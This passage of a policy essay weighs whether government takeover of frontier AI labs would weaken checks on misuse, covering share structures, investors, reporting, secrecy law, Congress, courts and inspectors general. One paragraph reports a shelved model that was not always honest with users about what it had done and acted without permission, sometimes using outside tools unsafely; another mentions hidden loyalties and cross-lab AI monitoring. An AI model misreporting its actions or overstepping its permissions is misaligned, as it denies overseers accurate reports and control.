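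### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Public investors can block almost nothing at Anthropic. Together they can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven founders holds the other 50.1 percent through a single Class F share. Amazon and Google hold shares that normally carry no votes. The public's votes would matter if the founders could not agree, because the Class F votes would then be split in the same proportions as the public vote.

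The more important check is the board, which can dismiss a chief executive or turn down a contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the directors through a single Class T share. The four trustees in October included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff support can also make a leader hard to remove, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

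Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and at a listed company the stake they need is at most $2 million in stock. In practice the duty mostly protects the directors by making it easier for them to turn down profitable work. An investor could not force Anthropic to drop its two limits to win back the Pentagon, or to adopt stricter ones.

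Putting so much control into two shares could make Anthropic cheaper for the government to take over. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of it for $200 million, or take control for $102 million by seizing 51 percent. At Anthropic, it could take control by seizing only the Class F and Class T shares, neither of which has any claim on the company's profits. Porcaro expects a court would award something for them because control has value, but perhaps far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to list. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim because Anthropic had warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests.

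No court has ruled on such a scheme. American courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, not what the government gained, which helps Porcaro's argument. But the Class F share expires if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders as members for 90 days, so it might expire soon after the government took it. Porcaro also expects lawsuits and many engineers to leave. He thought the S-1 might not mention the danger, although Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks. Other labs have a similar weakness. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta's stock but controls 61 percent of the votes, and a nonprofit with 26 percent of OpenAI appoints its whole board.

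### Whether investors object to misuse

Investors do sometimes punish misuse, usually after someone else has exposed it. In 2015 Facebook discovered that a researcher had passed data on tens of millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. For more than two years it kept telling investors that such misuse might happen. After newspapers revealed the affair in 2018, the SEC accused Facebook of presenting a known event as hypothetical, and in 2019 the company paid $100 million to settle without admitting the charge. A lab that knew of actual misuse would run the same risk if it told investors only that misuse was possible. But the SEC brought its case against Facebook far too late to prevent the misuse.

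Shareholders have shown less interest in what governments do with a product. In 2019 some Amazon investors proposed that the company stop selling its facial-recognition software to government agencies unless the board concluded that the software did not contribute to rights violations. That proposal received about 2 percent of the votes, and a milder one asking for an independent study received about 28 percent. Amazon suspended sales to the police a year later, in response to public anger during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

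Investors may even want a lab to give in to the government. Anthropic's refusal risked several billion dollars of revenue to keep limits that earned it nothing directly, and a shareholder who cared only about returns could reasonably have called that a bad trade. Amazon and Google have more influence than other investors because Anthropic depends on their computing power, but their own military contracts might lead them to pass the government's pressure on to Anthropic instead of shielding it.

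Investors' power to withhold new money could matter more than their votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will have to keep raising money from investors or lenders. They could refuse to fund a lab that was helping a president spy on opponents, but only if they knew, and such a program would almost certainly be classified.

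### The government as a shareholder

When the government buys part of a listed company, the other shareholders keep their rights and the company keeps filing reports. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington has bought stakes in little more than a year, including some in chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. She calls the stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy", and contrasts them with earlier bailouts, which were meant to rescue troubled companies.

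Intel came first, in August 2025, when the government took 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, and became its largest shareholder. Much of the $8.9 billion price was grant money the government already owed Intel under a 2022 law to support chipmaking.

When the government took a stake in Intel, it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Even so, an executive has good reason to listen to a shareholder that also regulates the company, buys its products and can prosecute it. Intel did continue to disclose risks to its other investors, warning them within days of the deal that the government's stake could hurt its foreign sales and bring new restrictions.

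Altman proposed that the government take a five percent stake in each lab. At Anthropic, that stake would carry almost no voting power, because public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. But a scandal at the company would then cost the Treasury money, so officials might be slower to expose one, even if the company alone was to blame.

A national project would have no shareholders. It would answer for its money to the congressional committees that write the budget, and taxpayers could not sue as a company's investors can. William Richardson, a taxpayer, sued to make the government publish the CIA's spending, citing the Constitution's requirement of "a regular Statement and Account" of public money. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no right to bring the case.

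| | Listed company | Company partly owned by the state | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money | Customers, investors and lenders | The same, plus the government | Congress |
| What it publishes | Audited accounts, main risks and major lawsuits | The same | Budget documents, with little about secret programs |
| Who can sue over false financial statements | Shareholders and the SEC | The same, though the government is also an owner | Taxpayers generally cannot |
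| Who can remove its leaders | The board | The board, perhaps under government pressure | The president |

The SEC is a weaker safeguard than the table suggests. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably fire its commissioners at will, so a president could discourage it from pursuing a lab that was helping him. Shareholders, however, can sue without the SEC's permission.

### How reporters learn about labs

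Most reporting on labs draws on leaks, former employees, court files and the labs' own safety reports. Reuters had seen Anthropic's prospectus by 2 October, more than three weeks before the company published it, as Business Standard shows. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails in which the founders argued over who would control the company, and Anthropic's lawsuit revealed the Pentagon's emails. Labs choose what to include in their safety reports, but reporters can ask about the technical details. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

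OpenAI's decision not to release a model shows how these sources combine. On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

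Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision that day. The New York Times also reported it, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The public therefore learned about a dangerous tendency in a model it would never use. Product testing by outsiders could not have revealed this, because nobody outside OpenAI had the model.

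But OpenAI supplied much of the explanation, and the decision made the company look responsible. The episode is evidence that a lab will discuss a problem it has dealt with, but weaker evidence that reporters can find one it is hiding. The Times's report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about model testing is more encouraging, since the company gained nothing from it. Neither story was about people at a lab using a working model for a sinister purpose. In that case, testers would have no reason to complain about the model, and far fewer people might know what it was for.

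News organizations also have their own interests. News Corp, which owns the Journal, agreed in 2024 to sell OpenAI access to its articles, while the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Having several news organizations helps, much as having several labs does, because one may publish what another missed or dropped.

### Secrecy inside the government

A takeover would let officials classify a lab's work. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, they can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, so they ordinarily cannot classify what a lab discovers with its own money. The order also forbids classifying anything to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. That rule is hard to enforce because the officials who decide what to classify may have their own misconduct or embarrassment to hide, and outsiders cannot challenge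 the classification of a document they don't know exists.

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies, but it has nine exemptions. The first covers properly classified information. Others cover trade secrets and confidential business information, officials' internal deliberations, and records that another law keeps secret. An agency can sometimes refuse even to say whether a record exists. A requester can sue, but judges usually defer to officials on what would harm national security. The Act would still apply to unclassified records of a national AI project, such as some of those on purchasing and staffing. Records about the project's capabilities and its work for the president would probably be exempt as classified.

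Reporters' physical access to the military has also shrunk. In October 2025 the Pentagon told them to accept new rules or lose the badges that let them into the building. The rules let officials treat a reporter as a security risk for soliciting information that the department had not authorized for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly every major news organization refused, including Fox News, Hegseth's former employer, and most of the Pentagon's regular reporters handed in their badges.

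The New York Times sued that December. In March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment and was too vague to be fair. The Pentagon appealed and issued replacement rules that required reporters to have an escort. In April Friedman found that the Pentagon had failed to comply with his order. Reporters still cover the military from outside the building, so a badge is useful but not essential. They lose more when sources fear discovery, and the government can investigate leaks in ways no company can. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her devices while investigating a contractor accused of mishandling classified documents.

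### The hydrogen bomb article

The government can occasionally block an article before it is published. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that excessive secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. After the Energy Department saw a draft, the government sued to stop publication.

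Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought the bomb was different, and in March he barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would harm free speech, but wrongly letting it publish might contribute to nuclear war. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

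The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and no higher court ruled on it. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. If Congress passed one, a researcher at a private lab could commit a crime by describing their own discovery, and private ownership would do little to keep the subject open to public discussion. The case also shows that knowledge is hard to suppress when several people can work it out independently. That would help reporters cover a general technique, but not a particular misuse that only five people knew about.

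### Why a company can be harder to see into

Defenders of public ownership can fairly reply that the Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies and not to companies, so nobody can use it to demand OpenAI's internal test results. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover a private group's research data, even though the government had paid for the research, because no agency had obtained the data. Michaels made a similar complaint about government contractors.

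Federal agencies also have a legal duty to keep records, while a company mostly decides for itself what to save until a lawsuit is likely and it has to preserve evidence. Judges in several cases have criticized Google for automatically deleting employees' chats even after that point. Senior Trump administration officials also used a group chat with disappearing messages to discuss air strikes on Yemen in March 2025, and the public found out because one of them had added a magazine editor by mistake.

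Reporters also have constitutional rights against the government that they do not have against a company. The Times could sue over Pentagon press badges, for example, but it has no right of access to Anthropic's offices. A lab can choose which reporters to brief and stop speaking to one who annoys it. If most of a state project's work stayed unclassified, the public might well learn more about it than it does about a private lab today.

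Public-records requests sometimes expose a company through its customers. Clearview AI built a facial-recognition system from billions of photographs taken from websites, and sold it to police forces with almost no publicity. Researchers asked police departments for records on facial recognition, and Atlanta's released a confidential legal memo that Clearview had given to potential customers. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill used such records in the January 2020 article that made the company famous. But these customers were local police forces, which could not classify their purchases, and similar requests would not have exposed a contract with the NSA.

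A private lab is therefore more open than the state in some ways. Its investors get audited accounts and a list of lawsuits, which a secret program never publishes, and its employees can usually talk to a reporter without risking prison. It is less open in other ways, because outsiders can't get its test results and internal chats without a court order. Employees matter most for exposing a plot to seize power, because accounts and ordinary records requests would seldom reveal one.

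### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who risked his shares by refusing to promise silence, thinks the question of ownership can distract from secrecy. His *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues that a lab whose AI had automated its research might hide its progress from everyone except a small group inside the lab and perhaps a few officials.

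He saw two dangers in this. The group would have to decide whether its AI was under control without help from most of the people who study that problem. Its members might convince themselves too easily that it was, because they would be in a hurry and would have staked their careers on the project. They could also decide whom the AI should obey, and nobody outside would know enough to object. Both dangers exist whether the group works for a company or a president.

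One objection to openness is that it helps competitors. If a lab announced that it had automated its research, rivals and the Chinese government might speed up, and they could learn how to do it from a detailed account. Kokotajlo's proposals avoid some of this. In *Time* in 2024, he and Dean Ball, who disagree about much else, suggested that labs disclose their most advanced capabilities, the goals they train into their models and their reasons for thinking the models safe. A lab could publish all of that while keeping its weights and methods secret. It would still reveal roughly how far ahead it was, which both generals and chief executives dislike doing.

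A state project could adopt the same rules if the president agreed, but military secrecy makes this less likely. The army did publish an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

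## The checks that come with the state

Supporters of a takeover can reply that a government already has better restraints than a company does. A president has to win an election, get money from Congress and obey the Constitution, whereas nobody elected Dario Amodei, and he could drop Anthropic's limits at any time. In 1945 General Groves and two senior science officials similarly told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Aschenbrenner also trusts old institutions to provide these restraints.

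The fourth premise of the case against a takeover is that public checks would act too slowly, or that the people running them would learn too little. Some of these checks are stronger than this, but nearly all depend on information that the executive branch controls.

### Limits that bind a government and not a company

Most constitutional rights protect people from the government, not from companies. A private lab may turn customers away because of their political opinions unless a statute forbids it, but a federal lab that did so would violate the First Amendment. Similarly, the Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except with their consent, under a specific statute or for authorized law enforcement. A company might break no law by compiling files on the president's critics for its own use, but an agency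 probably would.

These limits apply directly to a lab only if it counts as part of the government. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak for refusing to display his political billboard. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak because Congress had created it by a special law for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The Constitution would also bind a national AI lab set up the same way.

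A five percent government stake in OpenAI would not meet that test. Soft nationalization could therefore give officials a lot of influence over a lab while leaving the lab itself outside these limits. The officials would still have to obey the Constitution, and in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Court confirmed that government officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on their behalf.

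Public ownership would also weaken a protection for customers' privacy. The government now generally needs a warrant or another legal order to get customers' conversations from a lab, and the lab can contest it. If the government owned the lab, it would already have the conversations. The Fourth Amendment would still limit what officials could do with them, but there would be no independent company to challenge a demand for them.

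### Elections and the power of the purse

In November 2026 voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, so from January the president's opponents will run every committee that could oversee an AI project. But national elections come only every two years, which is far too slow to stop a seizure of power. Voters also cannot judge a secret project or vote out a second-term president, who cannot run again.

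Congress can act between elections by withholding money. The Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, and an official who knowingly spends without one commits a crime. Either house can refuse new funding without the president's consent. This is the closest public equivalent to a company's refusal, and it could work better because one house is enough to block funding, whereas every competing lab would have to refuse. If each lab and each house independently refused half the time, the illustrative figure used earlier, four labs would all refuse only 6 percent of the time, while at least one house would refuse 75 percent of the time.

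The calculation assumes that the two houses decide independently, which is not really true, and that both know what the money is for. If Congress had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering a misuse, the 75 percent would fall to 7.5 percent. Congress could hardly overlook the cost of a national AI project's computers, but once the project had them, using them to spy on the president's opponents would add almost nothing to the budget.

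Presidents can also find money elsewhere. In 2019 Congress gave Trump about a quarter of what he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared a national emergency and redirected billions of dollars from the military. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution, and the Supreme Court let construction continue while lawsuits over the funding went on.

### Congressional investigations

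The best evidence that public checks work comes from the 1970s. From 1945 to 1975, in a program called Shamrock, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without warrants. The companies' private ownership did not restrain the government. A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed the program in November 1975, over the Ford administration's objections. The committee's work led to permanent intelligence committees in Congress and to the 1978 law that created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

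But the Senate set up the Church Committee only after The New York Times reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Shamrock had run for 30 years by the time the committee revealed it.

Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, but the executive branch often resists. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which works for the president, decides whether to bring charges. Congress can also sue, but that takes time. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

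Congress may find it easier to question Sam Altman than the director of a national AI project. A company can't claim executive privilege, which presidents use to keep some communications confidential, and the Justice Department usually has less reason to protect a company than a government project. In this respect, a takeover would weaken congressional oversight as well as the private checks.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress, so they can disclose secrets there that a lab employee with a clearance could not safely reveal. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting he had called that night and put thousands of pages into the record.

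But members rarely use this power. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew about the NSA's collection of phone records. They warned that the government had secretly interpreted the law in a way that would anger Americans, but they did not say what it was doing. The public learned about the collection two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Courts and secret programs

Judges can act quickly when a dispute is public. The Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills within eight weeks, and Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. Both cases were possible because the companies knew what the government had done to them and could pay lawyers to fight it. After a takeover, the lab would have no separate owners to bring such a case.

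Individuals would find it harder to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was collecting their communications. The Supreme Court threw out the case five to four because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would certainly monitor them soon. People who suspected that a secret AI project was compiling files on them would probably face the same problem.

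The government can also withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. The leading precedent is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. Their widows sued, and the Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal. When the report became public decades later, it contained evidence of maintenance failures but little about the secret equipment.

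Even when judges can see the evidence, they often defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Judges have reason to defer, because they know less about military threats than generals do. But a president who wanted to misuse an AI project could describe almost any use as a matter of national security.

### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

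The Manhattan Project shows how little Congress can know about a program it funds. According to the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, officials at first used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. When they wanted $800 million more in 1944, they briefed a few congressional leaders, who hid the request in a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew the money was for an atomic bomb.

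Other members of Congress complained about the cost. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, reported growing impatience in Congress with a project that had already cost $1.2 billion (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The War Department had refused to let a committee led by Senator Harry Truman visit the plutonium works in Washington State.

Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was. He recommended showing Engel a rough list of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen see the main sites. Engel and several colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee,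 according to Statecraft.

Most members of Congress had no chance to judge the Manhattan Project or the bomb's likely use. They would probably have paid for it if they had all known, because the country was at war and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project cost about $2 billion, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Officials kept the secret better from Congress than from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, and describes the minimal notice given to Congress as a model for later secret programs.

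### A committee with a right to know

After the war, Congress built a much stronger system. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb. It put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge, and the president could remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The same wording protected Federal Trade Commission members until *Trump v. Slaughter*, so Congress probably could not rely on it to protect the members of a national AI board.

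*Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from copying the other half of the system, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each house, with no more than five in each group from the same party. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty on atomic matters. The committee averaged about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to 10, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service study of whether Congress should create a similar committee for intelligence.

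The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusual access to nuclear secrets. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee could also delay or block some decisions, including plans to share restricted atomic data with other countries. In 1983 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to veto executive decisions without passing a law, but Congress can still require notice and a waiting period before an agency acts.

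The committee's record on speed and independence is less encouraging. It was fairly passive until late 1949, more than five years after the secret $800 million. It then became a strong supporter of atomic energy and sometimes pushed the cautious commission to expand. Symington was shocked at how closely the committee's staff worked with navy officers who wanted more nuclear submarines. By 1976 a public advocacy group was calling it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year. A joint committee on AI might similarly attract members who wanted the national project to succeed, and who would be good at finding delays and waste but less eager to find reasons to stop it.

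### The plutonium experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it. Officials used the results to set safety rules for workers. The experiments began under wartime secrecy, but the civilian Atomic Energy Commission chose to keep them secret in peacetime.

In December 1946 a medical officer recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. The commission refused because, as one of its officers wrote, the report could lead to "a devastating lawsuit". The patients' consent had not been documented. This account comes from *The AEC's Reaction*, part of the 1995 final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a presidential panel. An April 1947 letter, quoted in the Deseret News' *Smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994), extended the policy to any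 document about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

The commission said publicly that it kept information secret only for national security. It also denied sponsoring human experiments while one of its divisions advertised their success, according to the Advisory Committee's *ACHRE Report*. The rules for deciding which experiments to release were also secret. A fuller report on the injections, written in 1950, was not available to the public until 1971.

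Researchers had published some of the radiation experiments in medical journals, according to the Advisory Committee's chapter on secrecy, and a House subcommittee issued a critical report in 1986. But most Americans first heard about the experiments in late 1993, after an Albuquerque newspaper identified several of the plutonium patients.

The commission decided to hide the injections just as the Joint Committee was starting work. The committee had a legal right to full information, but that right was of limited use because its members did not know what to ask for. Courts could not help patients who did not know what doctors had done to them. Doctors at two private universities, Chicago and Rochester, took part, and neither university exposed the program. As with Shamrock, independent institutions helped keep the secret once they worked on it for the government.

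### Why classified AI is harder to oversee

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised President Biden's National Security Council, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will make this problem worse. Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing what national security agencies do, and AI adds a second layer because even the officials who use a model often cannot tell why it made a recommendation. In an earlier Just Security essay of the same title, she writes that Congress lacks the staff and expertise for oversight and that courts largely defer to the executive.

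If an AI system helps choose a target and the strike kills the wrong people, members of Congress may not learn that AI was involved, and so may not know that the incident deserves an investigation. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially one trained by a contractor. A takeover might help, since the lawyers could more easily question people in a government lab.

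Deeks wants Congress to pass a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled partly on the law for covert action (operations abroad that the government does not acknowledge). The president must approve each covert action in writing and report it to Congress, but in extraordinary cases may tell only eight members, about as many as knew about the Manhattan Project. She also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff.

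Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, supports more reporting but questions whether the model used for covert action fits AI. A covert action is a separate event that officials can report, while an AI system may make or influence decisions all day. Congress would have to specify which of those decisions officials must report. Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff could evaluate what they were told. She sees a promising precedent in a law that requires the government to review important surveillance court opinions for release, which has helped the public learn how some programs work.

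Deeks also hopes that technology companies, foreign allies and state governments will act as checks. Patel, writing in 2025, thought companies were too eager for military work to restrain anyone. Anthropic's refusal the following year showed that at least one was willing to try, though the Pentagon replaced it. A takeover would remove the companies as independent checks and greatly weaken state governments.

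### What happened to the inspectors general

Inspectors general audit federal agencies and investigate misconduct from the inside. They can often see classified material, which makes them the best substitute within government for the outside experts who can now detect misuse. The CIA's inspector general began reviewing the agency's secret detention and interrogation program in January 2003. He questioned its legality and effectiveness in a classified report in May 2004, and weeks later the director temporarily suspended the harshest techniques. The public did not see most of the report until 2009.

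An inspector general can therefore affect a secret program in a little over a year, but the executive can limit what the inspector general investigates. The defense secretary may stop his department's inspector general from investigating certain subjects, including intelligence and sensitive military plans, if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must receive notice within 30 days.

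The president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did with at least 17 in January 2025. The Defense Department's was one of them (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*). The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the officials sued. In September a judge ruled that the firings were illegal but refused to reinstate them (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*). She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and remove them again after 30 days, according to CBS News.

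By November 2026 Trump had fired 19 of the 40 Senate-confirmed officials responsible for oversight within the executive branch, and 22 of the posts were vacant. These counts come from *Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical* (2026) by CREW, an advocacy group that often opposes him. The 40 are mostly inspectors general, but they also include the head of the government ethics office and officials who handle whistleblower cases. Inspector general offices in Cabinet departments have shrunk by an average of 19 percent since the end of 2024, according to Newhouse's *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (2026).

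These offices also issued 15 percent fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than their average for 2020 to 2024 (Katz and Alms, 2026, *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*). The number of reports is a poor measure of their quality. But Trump also chose a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs as that department's inspector general, so some replacements may be less willing to investigate.

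Trump also removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs. One of them was Edward Felten, a computer scientist with the skills to understand an AI system. In May 2025, a judge ordered the government to reinstate him and a colleague, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It is doubtful that members of such a board would still be protected from removal after *Slaughter*. Deeks had suggested the board as a possible model for overseeing national security AI, and Patel called this type of oversight critical.

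### Why state laws would not reach a federal project

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A doctrine called intergovernmental immunity would probably exempt a national project from these duties. It bars states from regulating the federal government directly, or discriminating against it or its contractors, unless Congress clearly consents. The doctrine dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not tax the national bank. In 1920 the Court held that Maryland could not require a mail-truck driver to have a state license.

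Contractors are a harder case because states can apply many ordinary laws to them, such as general taxes. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for sick contract workers at Hanford, the former Manhattan Project plutonium site, to get compensation, because the law applied only to people working for the federal government there. SB 53 does not single out federal contractors, so California might argue that it still covered a private company running the project. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2022, when it ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention because the ban would have given the state control over federal operations.

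State prosecutors would keep some influence, because a president cannot pardon state crimes. But federal officials are immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorized and that they reasonably considered necessary to their duties. A researcher who helped a president spy on opponents would probably claim this immunity.

Congress could waive the federal government's immunity, as it has for many state pollution laws. It could require a national AI project to publish a safety framework under SB 53 and report incidents to California. The military would probably object to giving classified information to state officials, so a workable version might send the reports to congressional staff with security clearances instead.

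### Which public checks could replace private ones

The table shows how soon each check could act and what the executive branch would have to provide for it to work.

| Public check | How soon it could act | What it needs from the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Up to two years | Public information about the project |
| Appropriations | Usually the next budget | An honest account of what the money is for |
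| Subpoenas | Weeks if officials cooperate, years if they refuse | Witnesses and documents |
| Courts | Weeks in an open dispute; years or never in a secret one | Evidence, and obedience to rulings |
| Inspectors general | About a year | Access, staff and job security |
| State regulation | Only after Congress consents | Compliance with state law |

Congress's power to withhold funding could substitute for a company's refusal. Congress has no competitor that would fund the project instead, and it represents voters, which a company's chief executive does not. Constitutional limits are also an improvement over private ownership if the misuse is open enough for someone to sue. Someone who expects a national project to work mostly in public has good reason to prefer these checks to the goodwill of a few companies.

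A state takeover would probably mean a classified military project, where public checks are much worse at detecting misuse. Inspectors general would be the natural replacement for rival labs, but the president, whom they would most need to watch, can dismiss them. Public checks also provide no counterweight, since neither Congress nor the courts have frontier AI of their own. If soldiers or machines obeyed an unlawful order, a judge's ruling might come too late or have no effect.

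The new Congress can reduce the first weakness from January 2027 without waiting for the president. Its committees can subpoena the companies and ask how the government chooses covered models. The Senate can reject nominees for inspector general who seem too close to the officials they would investigate, although it cannot make the president nominate better ones. Each house can create an AI committee by its own vote and hire technical staff, but Congress would have to pass a law to give such a committee the Joint Committee's legal right to information.

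Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head the president cannot fire alone. The GAO could build the expertise to examine a national project, and its investigators would not owe their jobs to the president. They would still need access to the models and to records of how officials used them, which the executive could refuse. Congress could make that access a condition of funding, and it would have the most leverage before a takeover, while the president still needed its money and a law authorizing the project.

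## The conditions under which several developers protect

Several private developers could supply the detection and counterweight that public checks lack, but simply having several is not enough. They protect the public only to the extent that four conditions hold:

- Comparable capability: at least one rival is close enough to the leader to understand its systems and defend against them.
- Independence from the state: the developers can afford to displease the government, which may be their customer, regulator or shareholder.
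- A real power to refuse: a developer has the legal right to say no, can survive the punishment, and is hard to replace.
- Visibility: people outside a project can see enough of its work to notice misuse.

A developer can refuse even if it has no rivals, but detection and counterweight both need capable rivals that can see what is going on and are independent enough to report or resist it.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Whether a rival is close enough, for example, depends on how quickly the leader could exploit its lead. If the leader needs six months to turn a new model into working weapons, a rival three months behind will have a similar model in time to respond. If the model only has to break into weapons the army already owns, a three-month gap may be too long.

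The conditions can also conflict, since close rivals make each lab easier to replace.

### Four possible arrangements

If one private lab is a year ahead of the rest, experts at other labs might be unable to tell whether it has hidden a loyalty in its models. At Anthropic's recent pace, a year could mean several generations of models. A large lead also rules out a safeguard that Forethought suggests, in which labs of similar capability supply AI systems that monitor each other in high-stakes settings, limiting the harm from any one lab's disloyal systems.

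If the leading lab had no close rivals, its refusal would carry great weight, but the government would also be more tempted to compel it. The public would depend on the lab's own staff, board and investors, and on reporters and regulators, to keep it in check. The argument against a takeover is weakest in this case, because there is no close competition to lose and the government would at least have to obey the Constitution. A takeover would still end the lab's ability to refuse the president, and it could do more harm if it also stopped other labs from catching up.

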